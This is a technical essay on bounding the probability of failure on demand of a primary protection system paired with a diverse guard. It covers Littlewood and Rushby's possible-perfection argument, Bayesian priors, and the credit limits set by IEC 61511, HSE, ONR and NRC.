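The calculation assumes that the recorded failures are a random sample of those the primary will have in future. There are several ways in which they may not be:

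- **Unrepresentative records.** People record the failures they notice, and these may also be the easiest for a guard to detect. Suppose another 100 failures went unnoticed and the guard would have caught only 20 of them. It would then have missed 90 out of 200, or 45%, and the true factor would be about two. Records from a plant with a different mix of demands can mislead in the same way, and thirty records of one disturbance count for little more than a single record.
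- **Repaired faults.** Once engineers have corrected the faults behind the recorded failures, the primary's remaining failures come from other faults. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults which cause frequent failures tend to show themselves, and so get removed, before the rarer ones. In data on some large systems that they cite, about a third of the faults caused errors only once in about 5,000 years of execution. A guard that caught the common failures may do worse on the rare ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, about which the old records contain no evidence at all.
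- **Artificial failures.** Engineers can plant faults in the primary or feed it false sensor readings. This can reveal a gap in the guard's coverage, but the share of planted failures that the guard catches depends on what the engineers thought of planting. If both design teams overlooked a rare condition, the people planting faults may overlook it too.

A related mistake is to let the guard's developers improve it using the same hundred failures that the assessor later uses to test it. The guard could then catch all of them without being any better at catching new ones.

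### Bayesian inference from joint tests

An assessor may also have joint test results in which both systems sometimes failed alone. Each demand has one of four outcomes. Let P_A and P_B be the two pfds and P_AB the probability that both fail:

| Outcome | Number observed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | r₁ | P_AB |
| Only the primary fails | r₂ | P_A − P_AB |
| Only the guard fails | r₃ | P_B − P_AB |
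| Neither fails | r₄ | 1 − P_A − P_B + P_AB |

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe how to use all four counts. The assessor first specifies a prior distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible combination of P_A, P_B and P_AB. The likelihood of the results is proportional to the product of the four probabilities in the table, each raised to the power of its count. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior distribution, from which the assessor can calculate the probability that the pair's pfd is below any given bound.

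The prior has to include a belief about dependence, and that belief can dominate the result. Suppose that both pfds are 10⁻⁴ and the assessor considers only two possibilities, that the systems fail independently or that the guard misses half of the primary's failures. In 30,000 demands each system fails three times, but never both on the same demand. These results are about 14 times more probable under independence. An assessor who began with even odds would become 93% sure of independence, with a mean pfd for the pair of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. With the same data, one who began 99% sure would get a mean pfd of 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 70 times lower.

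A third possibility is that the guard misses one in a hundred of the primary's failures. The results are only 3% more probable under independence than under this possibility, so the test barely changes the assessor's relative belief in 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶.

Because specifying a full prior is difficult, assessors are tempted to pick one that makes the calculation easy. Littlewood and colleagues examined two such choices. The first is the Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for four outcomes, which keeps its mathematical form when the assessor updates it. The posterior for P_AB then depends only on the number of joint failures and the total number of demands. For example, if the prior is uniform over the possible probabilities of the four outcomes, 10,000 demands without a joint failure lead to a mean pfd of 1/10,004 for the pair. The result is the same whether the guard caught a hundred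 failures of the primary in that test or the primary never failed, so this prior prevents the assessor from learning anything about P_AB from the guard's successes.

The other simplification treats the two pfds as known exactly, perhaps from long service. In one example, P_A is 0.001, P_B is 0.0005, and all values of P_AB from zero to 0.0005 are equally likely beforehand. After 10,000 demands with ten failures of A, five of B and none in common, the median for P_AB drops from 0.00025 to 0.00005. If all five failures of B coincide with failures of A, it rises to 0.00044. Both changes are sensible. But if neither system fails at all, the median also rises, to 0.00042, so a perfect test makes the pair look worse. With the individual pfds fixed, a demand without any failure is more likely when the failures coincide, because they then take up fewer demands. The good result therefore counts as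 evidence of dependence, since the assumption of exactly known pfds rules out the other explanation, that the systems are better than expected.

Littlewood and Povyakalo formalise the practice of multiplying cautious pfds by asking the assessor for a probability that the pair is "not worse than independence". Suppose both pfds are 10⁻⁴ and the assessor is 90% sure that the pair is no worse than independent. In the worst case, the guard is useless in the remaining 10% of cases, and the mean pfd is 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁵. For a mean pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁸, the assessor would have to be 99.99% sure, and no feasible test of the pair could justify that confidence.

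Another approach is to state only the beliefs that one can defend and find the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) derives the lowest confidence in a pfd bound that any such joint prior could give after observations of two systems. This prevents a convenient choice of prior from making the result look better than the evidence allows, but it supports only weaker claims.

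### Is a modest factor worth claiming?

Some engineers would give a guard no numerical credit unless somebody can quantify its benefit rigorously. Littlewood and Strigini report in 2011 that several practitioners they respect reject all probabilistic claims about design faults as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. There is a good practical argument for taking this position on guards. A manager who sees an estimate that the guard cuts missed demands by a factor of six may use it to accept a primary that is six times worse. If the recorded failures were unrepresentative and the real factor is two, the plant misses three times as many demands as it would have with the better primary and no guard.

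Giving the guard no credit amounts to assuming that it misses everything the primary misses, which is hard to maintain after the guard has caught 90 failures out of 100. In *A conservative bound for the probability of failure*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues derive such a bound for a diverse pair without assuming independence. Littlewood and Strigini hold that the limit on what assessors can claim depends on the system and the evidence available about it. They deny having set a fixed numerical limit, although others often attribute one to them.

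Much of the disagreement disappears once we consider the size of the claim, because a realistic amount of doubt about the assumptions weakens a modest claim far less than an ambitious one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the records are so misleading that the guard is useless against future failures. If its miss probability is otherwise 0.164, the average is 0.9 × 0.164 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.25, so the factor falls from six to four. Under a claim of independence, with a miss probability of 10⁻⁴, the same doubt reduces the factor from 10,000 to ten.

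A small factor is therefore reasonable when the guard has been exposed to a fair number of the primary's real failures, the faults behind them are still typical of the primary, and nobody has used those failures to tune the guard. No such records exist for a new guard on a primary that has hardly ever failed, so an assessor who claims even a factor of six must base it on something other than tests of that pair.

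## What does assurance of the guard add?

An assessor who has no record of the primary's failures can still examine how the guard works. If the guard is simple enough, the examination may give good reason to believe that it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby show that the assessor can then multiply the primary's pfd by the remaining probability that the guard has a design fault, without assuming that the two systems fail independently.

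### The two protection systems at Sizewell B

The idea came out of the difficulties of assessing Sizewell B in the early 1990s. Besides shutting the reactor down, the software-based primary system tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that such a complex program was free of faults, so the requirement was only a pfd of 10⁻³. An engineer might plausibly claim that the much simpler hard-wired secondary system has no faults.

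The two systems together had to reach 10⁻⁷. According to *The use of proof in diversity arguments* (Littlewood, 2000), the safety argument seems to have reached that figure by claiming 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary. Its proponents did not assume that the systems would fail independently. They considered 10⁻⁴ very pessimistic for such a simple system, and relied on that pessimism to make up for any dependence.

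Littlewood objects that this is a trade between two very different things, and that nobody can judge whether the margin is large enough without knowing how strong the dependence is. Suppose the secondary system's true pfd were 10⁻⁵, ten times better than claimed, but it failed only on demands where the primary also failed. The pair's pfd would then be 10⁻⁵, a hundred times worse than the 10⁻⁷ in the safety argument.

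His alternative is to treat the secondary system as possibly perfect. A guard is perfect if it would never miss a demand because of a design fault, however long it stayed in service. Littlewood and Rushby leave out random hardware failures, arguing that engineers understand them better. Perfection requires less than correctness, because a guard can depart from some detail of its specification and still be perfect if the departure never causes it to miss a demand.

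A pfd of zero is worth considering even though a pfd of 10⁻⁹ is so hard to believe, because, as Littlewood explains, the two claims need different kinds of evidence. Anyone who claims a tiny failure rate admits that there are faults but says that they rarely cause failures, and showing this would take an impractical amount of testing. To claim zero, engineers instead argue logically that the requirements are simple, that the formal specification captures them, and that they have proved the design correct against that specification.

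### How the bound works

Let pA be the primary's pfd, and let pB be the probability that the guard is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. This probability is different from the guard's pfd, because a guard with a single obscure fault is imperfect even if its pfd is very small.

1. The pair misses a demand only if both systems fail, and a perfect guard never fails. Every missed demand therefore requires a failure of the primary and an imperfect guard:

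   P(A and B fail) = P(A fails and B is imperfect) × P(B fails | A fails and B is imperfect)

2. Nobody knows the last factor, so Littlewood and Rushby set it to 1. In other words, they assume that an imperfect guard fails on every demand that defeats the primary. This can only make the result too high:

   P(A and B fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

3. Perfection is a property of the whole guard, not of its response to one demand. A guard that is imperfect today was imperfect yesterday, whatever demand arrives next. The primary fails on a proportion pA of demands whether the guard beside it is perfect or not, so:

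   P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

Together these steps give:

P(A and B fail) ≤ pA × pB

If the primary has a pfd of 10⁻³ and there is a 1% chance that the guard is imperfect, the pair's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. In 2000, Littlewood had to assume the independence in step 3, though he thought it more plausible than independent failure. Littlewood and Rushby later showed that this independence follows once the two probabilities are given.

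The third step does not work for two systems that both certainly contain faults. An assessor would have to replace "B is imperfect" with "B fails on this demand", and the chance of that depends on whether the primary has failed. In the earlier example where 1% of demands are hard, a failure of the primary raises that chance a hundredfold. The exact formula for such a pair contains the covariance of the two difficulty functions, which nobody knows for a real pair. By contrast, if one in a hundred guards built in a certain way has a fault, that fraction is the same for hard and easy demands.

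In step 2, Littlewood and Rushby assume the strongest possible dependence between failures. This dependence matters only if the guard is imperfect, which they argue is unlikely.

The argument also needs a property that rules out failure on every demand and does not vary from one demand to the next. A guard with a valid proof of correctness can still fail if the specification in the proof was wrong, so having such a proof does not qualify. The proof is evidence that the guard is perfect, and the assessor still has to judge how strong that evidence is.

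A guard can be perfect only for the demands it is meant to handle. In a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1989), Michael Spicer said that Sizewell B's primary system would protect against all faults in the plant, but its secondary system would protect only against the "less unlikely" ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of demands lay outside the secondary system's scope and that the primary missed one in a thousand demands of every kind. Even if the secondary system were certainly perfect within its scope, the pair's pfd would be 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵.

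### Chance and the assessor's doubt

The bound treats pA and pB as known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them. Littlewood and Rushby use a coin to illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty involved. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. This is aleatory uncertainty, which is in the world, and no amount of study removes it. If the coin may be biased, the probability of heads is also uncertain. This is epistemic uncertainty, and repeated tosses reduce it.

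An assessor's beliefs about the primary and the guard can depend on each other even though the events in step 3 are independent. If the primary fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether its developers misunderstood the requirements, and then whether the guard's developers did too.

For example, suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the engineers have understood the reactor correctly. If they have, the primary's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and the guard has a one in a thousand chance of being imperfect. If they have not, the primary's pfd is 10⁻² and the guard is certainly imperfect. The average pfd of the primary is then about 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the average probability of imperfection is about 1.1%. Multiplying these averages gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. But the correct bound is the average of the two products:

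0.99 × (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) + 0.01 × (10⁻² × 1) ≈ 10⁻⁴

This is about 46 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a shared misunderstanding.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that beliefs about the two systems can depend on each other for only one good reason, which is concern about something common to both, such as a wrong requirement or a shared mechanism. The difficulty of particular demands is not such a reason, because an assessor who learns that the primary handles some demands badly has learned nothing about whether the guard has a fault anywhere. They therefore put all the common doubt into a single term, C. This is the assessor's probability that there is a fault common to both systems, in which case they assume that the primary fails on every demand and that the guard is certainly imperfect. Let PA and PB be the assessor's average values for pA and pB if there is no such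 fault. Then:

P(A and B fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

The formula has the same form as the earlier one for layers with a shared component, but C measures an assessor's doubt rather than how often a part fails.

In their worked example, C is 10⁻⁵, PA is 10⁻³ and PB is 10⁻². The second term is almost exactly 10⁻⁵, so the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They consider testing on realistic demands feasible down to about 10⁻⁴, so it could easily support the value for PA. They think an assessor could plausibly defend a C of 10⁻⁷ for a pair with hardly any shared mechanism. They use the larger value of 10⁻⁵ because C must also cover any dependence between beliefs about the two systems. That figure comes from British claim limits, the lowest failure probabilities that assessors will accept.

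Even 10⁻⁵ is an optimistic value if we read C literally, because it would mean that only one project in a hundred thousand has a fault common to both systems, such as a wrong requirement. But it is very pessimistic to assume that such a fault defeats the primary on every demand. In the example with the misunderstood reactor, C would be 1%, and the formula would give a bound of about 10⁻², a hundred times too high. An assessor who can estimate how often the primary would fail if there were a common fault can multiply that figure by the probability of the fault. A value of 10⁻⁵ might then represent a 1% chance of a common fault that makes the primary fail on only one demand in a thousand. That is easier to defend, but it requires a further estimate about a mistake that nobody has yet identified.

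An incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows what C has to cover. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge. It generated the right commands, but a fault stopped it from sending them to the pumps. A separate device independently monitored the fuel level and generated a warning when it fell too low, but the computer responsible for cockpit warnings ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace these events to one conceptual mistake, in the requirements of both the fuel computers and the warning computer, about how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy.

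Proving that the warning computer met its requirements would not have helped, because the requirements were wrong. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a monitor check conditions taken directly from the safety case, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel between the tanks. These conditions differ in kind from the instructions the main software follows, so a mistake in one is less likely to appear in the other. For such a monitor on a continuously running system, Littlewood and Rushby replace the primary's pfd with its failure rate, and C with the rate of failures from shared mechanisms. They treat false alarms separately.

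### "Multiply the claims and add the doubts"

Some assessors would rather state a limit and their confidence in it than an average. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, prove a simple rule for combining such statements. If an assessor's doubt that pA is below a is αA, and the doubt that pB is below b is αB, then:

P(the pair's pfd is below a × b) ≥ 1 − (αA + αB)

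Littlewood and Rushby summarise this as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that the primary's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that the guard's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85% confident that the pair's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. The product can exceed 10⁻⁸ only if at least one of the two claims is wrong. The chance of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, however the two doubts are related.

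The rule places no limit on how bad the pair could be in the remaining 15% of cases. This matters to anyone who needs the probability that the system fails on the next demand, because that probability is an average over all cases. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻². The rule gives 90% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁷, but the average pfd could be as high as 0.05. In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that both claims are wrong together, and then the primary always fails and the guard is certainly imperfect.

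Knowing more about the bad cases reduces the average sharply. If the assessor is certain that pA is no worse than 10⁻³ and pB no worse than 10⁻¹, a 5% chance that both are that bad adds 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, so the average is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶. This is ten thousand times lower than 0.05, but the assessor has to justify being certain of both limits.

Littlewood and Povyakalo also show a legitimate way to multiply cautious figures. If the assessor raises the average for pA by one standard deviation of the beliefs about it, and does the same for pB, the product of the two raised figures is a safe upper limit on the pair's average pfd. For example, if the averages are 10⁻³ and 10⁻² and each standard deviation is twice the average, the limit is 3 × 10⁻³ × 3 × 10⁻² = 9 × 10⁻⁵, nine times the product of the averages. At Sizewell B, nobody could say how much caution was enough to cover the dependence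 between failures. The amount can be calculated here because the guard's figure is a probability of imperfection and the only dependence left is between the assessor's beliefs.

### The same calculation for an unassured guard

No one has an argument that an unassured guard is free of faults. If it is at all complex, it almost certainly contains some, so the assessor has to set its probability of imperfection, pB, close to 1. The bound pA × pB is then close to pA, the pfd of the primary alone.

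The guard might still catch nine in ten of the primary's failures, and the pair would then fail on a tenth as many demands as the primary alone. But Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning can't support a claim that the guard catches any, because they assumed in step 2 that an imperfect guard catches none of the primary's failures. Littlewood and Povyakalo state explicitly that none of their results apply when both systems are too complex for a claim of possible perfection. They say this is true of many real systems, including some for control and guidance.

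The table shows what an assessor could claim for the pair at different degrees of assurance, using Littlewood and Rushby's values of 10⁻⁵ for C and 10⁻³ for PA. The primary alone would have a pfd of at most 1.01 × 10⁻³ once C is included.

| Probability that the guard is imperfect | Upper limit on the pair's pfd | Improvement that the assessor can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no assurance) | 1.01 × 10⁻³ | none |
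| 0.5 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 times |
| 0.01 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 times |
| 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 92 times |
| 0 (certainly perfect) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 101 times |

Even weak assurance is useful. An assessor who could justify only an even chance that the guard was perfect could claim that it halved the number of missed demands. Very strong assurance adds little, because C soon dominates. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, uses a probability of imperfection of 10⁻³ in the example and obtains 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, just over half the figure for a probability ten times as high. If the primary's pfd and the guard's probability of imperfection were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵.

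Littlewood and Rushby offer two possible interpretations of this limit. One is that people should be sceptical of any claim to a much lower pfd, since such a claim would depend on assigning a tiny probability to common faults. The other is that their method is too crude for systems with extreme requirements, because C combines real common faults with mere dependence between beliefs.

Evidence that a guard is reliable is also different from evidence that it is perfect. Suppose that tests show a guard to have a pfd of 10⁻⁴ but also reveal a fault in it. Its probability of imperfection is then 1, and multiplying the primary's pfd by 1 doesn't reduce it. If the primary has a pfd of 10⁻³, the assessor can still claim 10⁻⁴ for the pair, because a pair fails no more often than either member.

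### Can perfection have a probability?

Littlewood and Rushby define the probability of imperfection as the chance that a program drawn from Eckhardt and Lee's imagined population of programs has at least one fault. A given guard either contains a fault or does not, so a 1% chance of imperfection refers to the draw from this population. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, describe it as drawing a ball from an urn in which the black balls are imperfect programs.

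This gives the probability a meaning, but no one can inspect the population of programs from which the guard is drawn. Zhao and colleagues accept that readers may be less comfortable with an endless series of programs than with an endless series of demands. An operator can watch many demands arrive, but developers normally build a guard only once. The population also has to consist of programs that comparable teams would write for the same problem using the same methods, so a company's record on other projects is only indirect evidence.

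An assessor has to judge how a fault could have survived the examination. According to the textbook chapter, the software that checks the proof may be unsound, or the formal specification may be inconsistent, contain an error or omit something. A misunderstanding of the requirements belongs in C and should not be counted again in the guard's probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a guard that has passed thorough analysis, but they admit that there is no experience of assessing such probabilities. They also hold that if the final assessment reveals a single failure in testing or a single fault in analysis, the claim of perfection is lost and the developers must replace the whole guard.

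Littlewood and Rushby find some support in aviation, where regulators accept software developed to the highest assurance levels for functions that may fail no more than about once in 10⁹ hours. Experience so far has borne out that judgement. They suggest that the certification process is best understood as collecting evidence of perfection. But a long record without failures is what one would expect both from perfect software and from software with a few faults that almost never cause a failure, which makes it hard to estimate the probability of perfection from tests.

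### A guard that is only nearly perfect

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, studied how much an assessor's belief in perfection should rise after a long run without failure. In the worst case, that belief should not rise at all, even if the run is infinitely long.

An example from the 2017 paper shows why. Suppose that 90% of the guards a process could produce are perfect and that 7.4% have a pfd above about 0.0014. The remaining 2.6% have smaller pfds, but the assessor doesn't know how small. Any of the 7.4% would almost certainly fail at least once in 100,000 test demands, so a guard that passes them all is very probably not one of them. But the 2.6% may all have pfds so low that no feasible test would expose them. If they do, the probability that the guard is imperfect falls from 10% to 2.8% after 100,000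 demands without failure, and it is still 2.8% after ten million.

Zhao and colleagues get round this by asking for slightly less than perfection. They call a guard quasi-perfect if its pfd is no higher than some very small number ε. Let pB now be the probability that the guard is not quasi-perfect. If it is not, they assume as before that it fails whenever the primary does, which contributes pA × pB. If it is quasi-perfect, the pair cannot fail more often than the guard, so this case contributes at most ε × (1 − pB). Adding the two gives:

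P(A and B fail) ≤ pA × pB + ε × (1 − pB)

When ε is zero, this is the original bound. Otherwise the assessor has to add ε without multiplying it by the primary's pfd, because the few failures of a nearly perfect guard could all occur on demands on which the primary also fails.

The choice of ε therefore matters a lot. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor protection system that meets about two demands a year for fifty years. A guard with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has a 99% chance of handling all hundred demands without failure, so its owner could probably never tell it from a perfect one. But if the primary's pfd is 10⁻³ and there is a 1% chance that the guard's is worse than 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁵ for a guard with a 1% chance of being imperfect. If ε is 10⁻⁷ instead, the two bounds are almost equal.

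Tests can greatly increase confidence in quasi-perfection. The next table continues the example with ε = 10⁻⁶ and a primary whose pfd is below 10⁻⁴. Zhao and colleagues have at least 85% confidence in each limit on the pair's pfd, because they allow 5% doubt about the primary and 5% about each of two assumptions about the population of guards.

| Test demands without failure | Chance that the guard is imperfect | Limit on the pair's pfd, from perfection | Chance that the guard is not quasi-perfect | Limit on the pair's pfd, from quasi-perfection |
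|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7% | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00013% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Both bounds are conservative, so an assessor may use whichever is lower. Up to 100,000 demands, that is the original bound. The extension's bound is lower only in the last row, and there the result comes mostly from the test itself. Ten million failure-free demands would support a pfd below 10⁻⁶ for the guard, and therefore for the pair, even if the assessor knew nothing about the primary or the population of guards. The other rows are more useful. A test of 100,000 demands would by itself support only about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the guard, so prior evidence that most such guards are perfect improves the claim roughly tenfold.

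All these methods depend on that prior evidence. If 22% of the guards in the example are perfect instead of 90%, the original bound after ten million demands is 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, hardly better than the primary's 10⁻⁴. Zhao and colleagues based the 22% loosely on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which six of the 27 student programs never failed. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative.

A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper doubted that assessors would be more willing to state a few limits on their beliefs than to describe those beliefs completely, since a mistake would have the same legal consequences. Zhao and colleagues concede that stating limits is still difficult, but reply that it is much easier than estimating how likely two fallible systems are to fail together. They add that an assessor who cannot justify even a few limits should not make a claim.

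## How much credit do safety standards give to such a guard?

Few assessors of working plants have the prior evidence that these calculations need. Most follow agreed industry rules, which set how much credit a protective layer can receive and what its owner must show first. Some of these rules cover layers that were not built to a safety standard, which are the closest real equivalents of an unassured guard.

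### A factor of ten in chemical plants

Chemical engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis to decide how much protection a plant needs. They estimate how often an event that could start an accident, such as a pump failure, will occur, and multiply that frequency by the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of each layer that could stop the accident. They may count only layers that pass a test of independence. They then compare the resulting accident frequency with a target.

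IEC 61511, the international standard for instrumented safety systems in the process industry, sets demanding rules for a plant's safety shutdown system. The ordinary control system, which keeps flows and temperatures where the operators want them, need not meet those rules, but engineers still program protective functions into it and want credit for them. Clause 9.3.2 limits the risk reduction factor of such a function to 10. This factor is 1 divided by the pfd, so engineers have to assume that the function fails on at least one demand in ten. Kenexis, an American safety consultancy, explained the relevant clauses in a podcast recorded in January 2025. Its president, Ed Marszal, has served since 1994 on an American committee that works on the standard.

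Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which a liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and may burst. The safety system then cuts off the fuel, but restarting the heater is slow and expensive. The tubes can usually survive for some time without flow, so many companies delay the shutoff and have the control system first turn the burner down to a minimum flame. Marszal thinks they deserve credit for this, because it makes the plant safer.

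They do not get the factor of 10 automatically. The equipment must be capable of a pfd of 0.1 at the company's test intervals. The function must also be specific to the hazard, secure against tampering and open to audit, and the company must document it and control changes to it. Above all, it must be independent of whatever started the accident and of the other layers.

Clause 9.3.4 also limits how many protective functions in the control system engineers may credit in one accident scenario. They may credit one if a fault in the control system starts the scenario, and two if something else does. Suppose the heater's pump fails once in ten years and the safety system has a pfd of 0.01. Engineers may count both the minimum flame and an alarm that prompts an operator to act, so the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ a year. If the flow controller fails equally often, they may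 count only one of the two, and the frequency is 10⁻⁴ a year. The safety system would then need a pfd of 0.001 to bring the frequency back to 10⁻⁵. Marszal adds that the minimum flame would probably not qualify in that case, because it relies on the same flow sensor as the failed controller.

He defends the limit of two with fault-tree analysis, which traces how component failures combine to cause an accident. If two functions share only the control system's processor, together they can reduce risk by a factor of 100, but three cannot reach 1,000 because they share the processor. In an invented example, the processor fails on 0.3% of demands and the separate parts of each function fail on 8%. Two functions then fail together with probability 0.003 + 0.997 × 0.08² ≈ 0.0094, which is a factor of 107. Three fail together with probability 0.0035, which is a factor of 285.

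Engineers can easily overlook what two layers share. Vendors may describe a control system as redundant because it has a backup controller. A note in IEC 61511 does not count that backup as an independent layer, because it shares firmware and other parts with the main controller. The backup also takes over only if the diagnostics detect that the main controller has failed. Similarly, the same fluid can plug two flow sensors at once, even if they have separate taps, and may plug a relief valve as well. Clause 9.4 therefore requires engineers to assess common causes of failure across all the layers, including the control system.

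Engineers also cannot avoid scrutiny of a very large claim by dividing it among several systems. According to Kenexis, clause 9.2 of the standard's 2016 edition singles out cases where engineers must reduce risk by a total factor of 10,000 or more, whether they plan to do so with one safety system, with several, or partly with the control system.

A guard with no specification, tests or records would not qualify for even a factor of ten. In *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises its inspectors to expect competent staff, a precise specification, accurate drawings, regular inspection and testing, and control over changes, even for functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less. Inspectors should also expect independence from control functions wherever that is reasonably practicable.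 A pfd of 0.1 is also practical to test, since about 30 failure-free demands support it with 95% confidence.

For major-hazard sites, HSE also limits the reliability that companies may claim for human operators. A company can typically claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm, or 0.01 at best if it has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A company that claims a pfd below 0.1 must treat the alarm system, including the operator, as a safety-related system with a formal integrity level.

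Under HSE's limit, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in eleven years. That limit concerns how often the system starts accidents, whereas the factor of 10 in IEC 61511 limits how much engineers may rely on it to stop them.

### Backups for nuclear reactors

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has directly limited claims about common-cause failure. In the 2014 edition of its safety assessment principles, ONR gives one failure in 100,000 demands as its judgement of the best that current data and analysis could support for a simple system. Littlewood and Rushby adopted the same figure for common faults. Suppose a cooling system has three identical pumps, any one of which is enough, and each fails on one demand in a hundred. Multiplying these probabilities gives one failure in a million demands, but the limit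 holds the claim at one in 100,000, even if a fourth pump is added.

ONR is revising these principles and aims to publish the final version in December (ONR, 2026). In ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the principle on common-cause failure (EDS.5) contains no number, but the reasoning is the same. Common-cause failure, not the number of redundant parts, limits the reliability of the whole system, and claims of high reliability are credible only with measures such as diversity and physical separation.

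Another draft principle, EDS.21, comes closer to the argument for multiplying. If designers cannot demonstrate the required reliability for one programmable safety system, they may use diverse systems and set a less demanding target for each. The design should then make it possible to demonstrate that the systems have no systematic faults in common, for example because they use different technologies. This condition is stricter than separate development, but meeting it would still not establish independent failure because, as Brilliant and colleagues found, programs with different faults can fail on the same inputs.

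American regulators address the problem without a numerical cap. A 1993 NRC policy required applicants to postulate common-cause failures of their digital systems, one at a time, and to analyse each accident with that failure present. If the failure could disable a safety function, they had to provide a diverse means of performing the same function or a different one. Veil explains in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that NRC staff later asked for more freedom to use risk information in deciding how much diversity a plant needs. The Commission responded in *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (May 2023), and the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) contains the current guidance for reviewers.

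The revised policy explicitly allows a backup that is not safety grade. According to NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, the backup must be of sufficient quality to perform its function reliably under the accident conditions. The applicant must also document why the same common-cause failure is unlikely to affect it. The backup may work automatically or depend on an operator, as long as it acts in time. Separately, the main control room must have displays and manual controls that are diverse from the digital system, unless the applicant proposes an equally safe alternative.

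This policy directs reviewers to the right probability, the conditional miss probability, by having them assume that the primary's software has failed and ask whether the backup would still work. But the answer is an engineering judgement that the backup is "unlikely" to fail for the same reason, which does not give an assessor a factor to multiply by.

Since 2023, applicants have had to provide a diverse backup only if a common-cause failure is risk significant and they cannot show that measures other than diversity deal with it adequately. This spares them from building backups that would hardly affect safety. However, an applicant who argues that a failure is not risk significant needs either a probability for the software failure, which is very hard to estimate, or a calculation showing that the risk would be acceptable even if the software failed.

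### Reducing demands on the assured system

An unassured layer can be useful even if it earns no credit as a guard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a "ladder" of three systems common in nuclear power plants. The control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If the plant strays from its normal state, a limitation system brings it back within a safe envelope while it keeps operating. If that fails, an assured shutdown system stops the reactor. Engineers build the first two systems carefully, but the safety case relies on the third. Bloomfield and Rushby think the limitation system almost certainly reduces demands on the shutdown system, which is valuable in itself because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

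A limitation system may also reduce accidents. Suppose a reactor strays outside its normal limits ten times a year and the shutdown system has a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Without a limitation system, the calculated accident rate is 10 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³ a year. If a limitation system deals with nine disturbances in ten, the shutdown system faces one demand a year, and the calculated rate falls to 10⁻⁴ a year.

The operators can check part of this calculation by counting shutdown demands. A fall from ten a year to one would be obvious within a year or two. What they can't see so easily is whether the pfd of 10⁻⁴ still applies. It was an average over all ten disturbances, and the limitation system may have removed the easy ones. In general:

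accident rate = disturbance rate × P(limitation fails) × P(shutdown fails | limitation fails)

The rule for a primary and a guard applies here too, with the limitation system as the primary. Suppose nine of the ten disturbances are slow, and the shutdown system fails on each of these with probability 10⁻⁵. The tenth is sudden, and the probability of failure is 9.1 × 10⁻⁴. The average is still 10⁻⁴. If the limitation system handles all the slow disturbances and none of the sudden ones, demands on the shutdown system fall by 90%, but the accident rate falls by only 9%, from 10⁻³ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁴.

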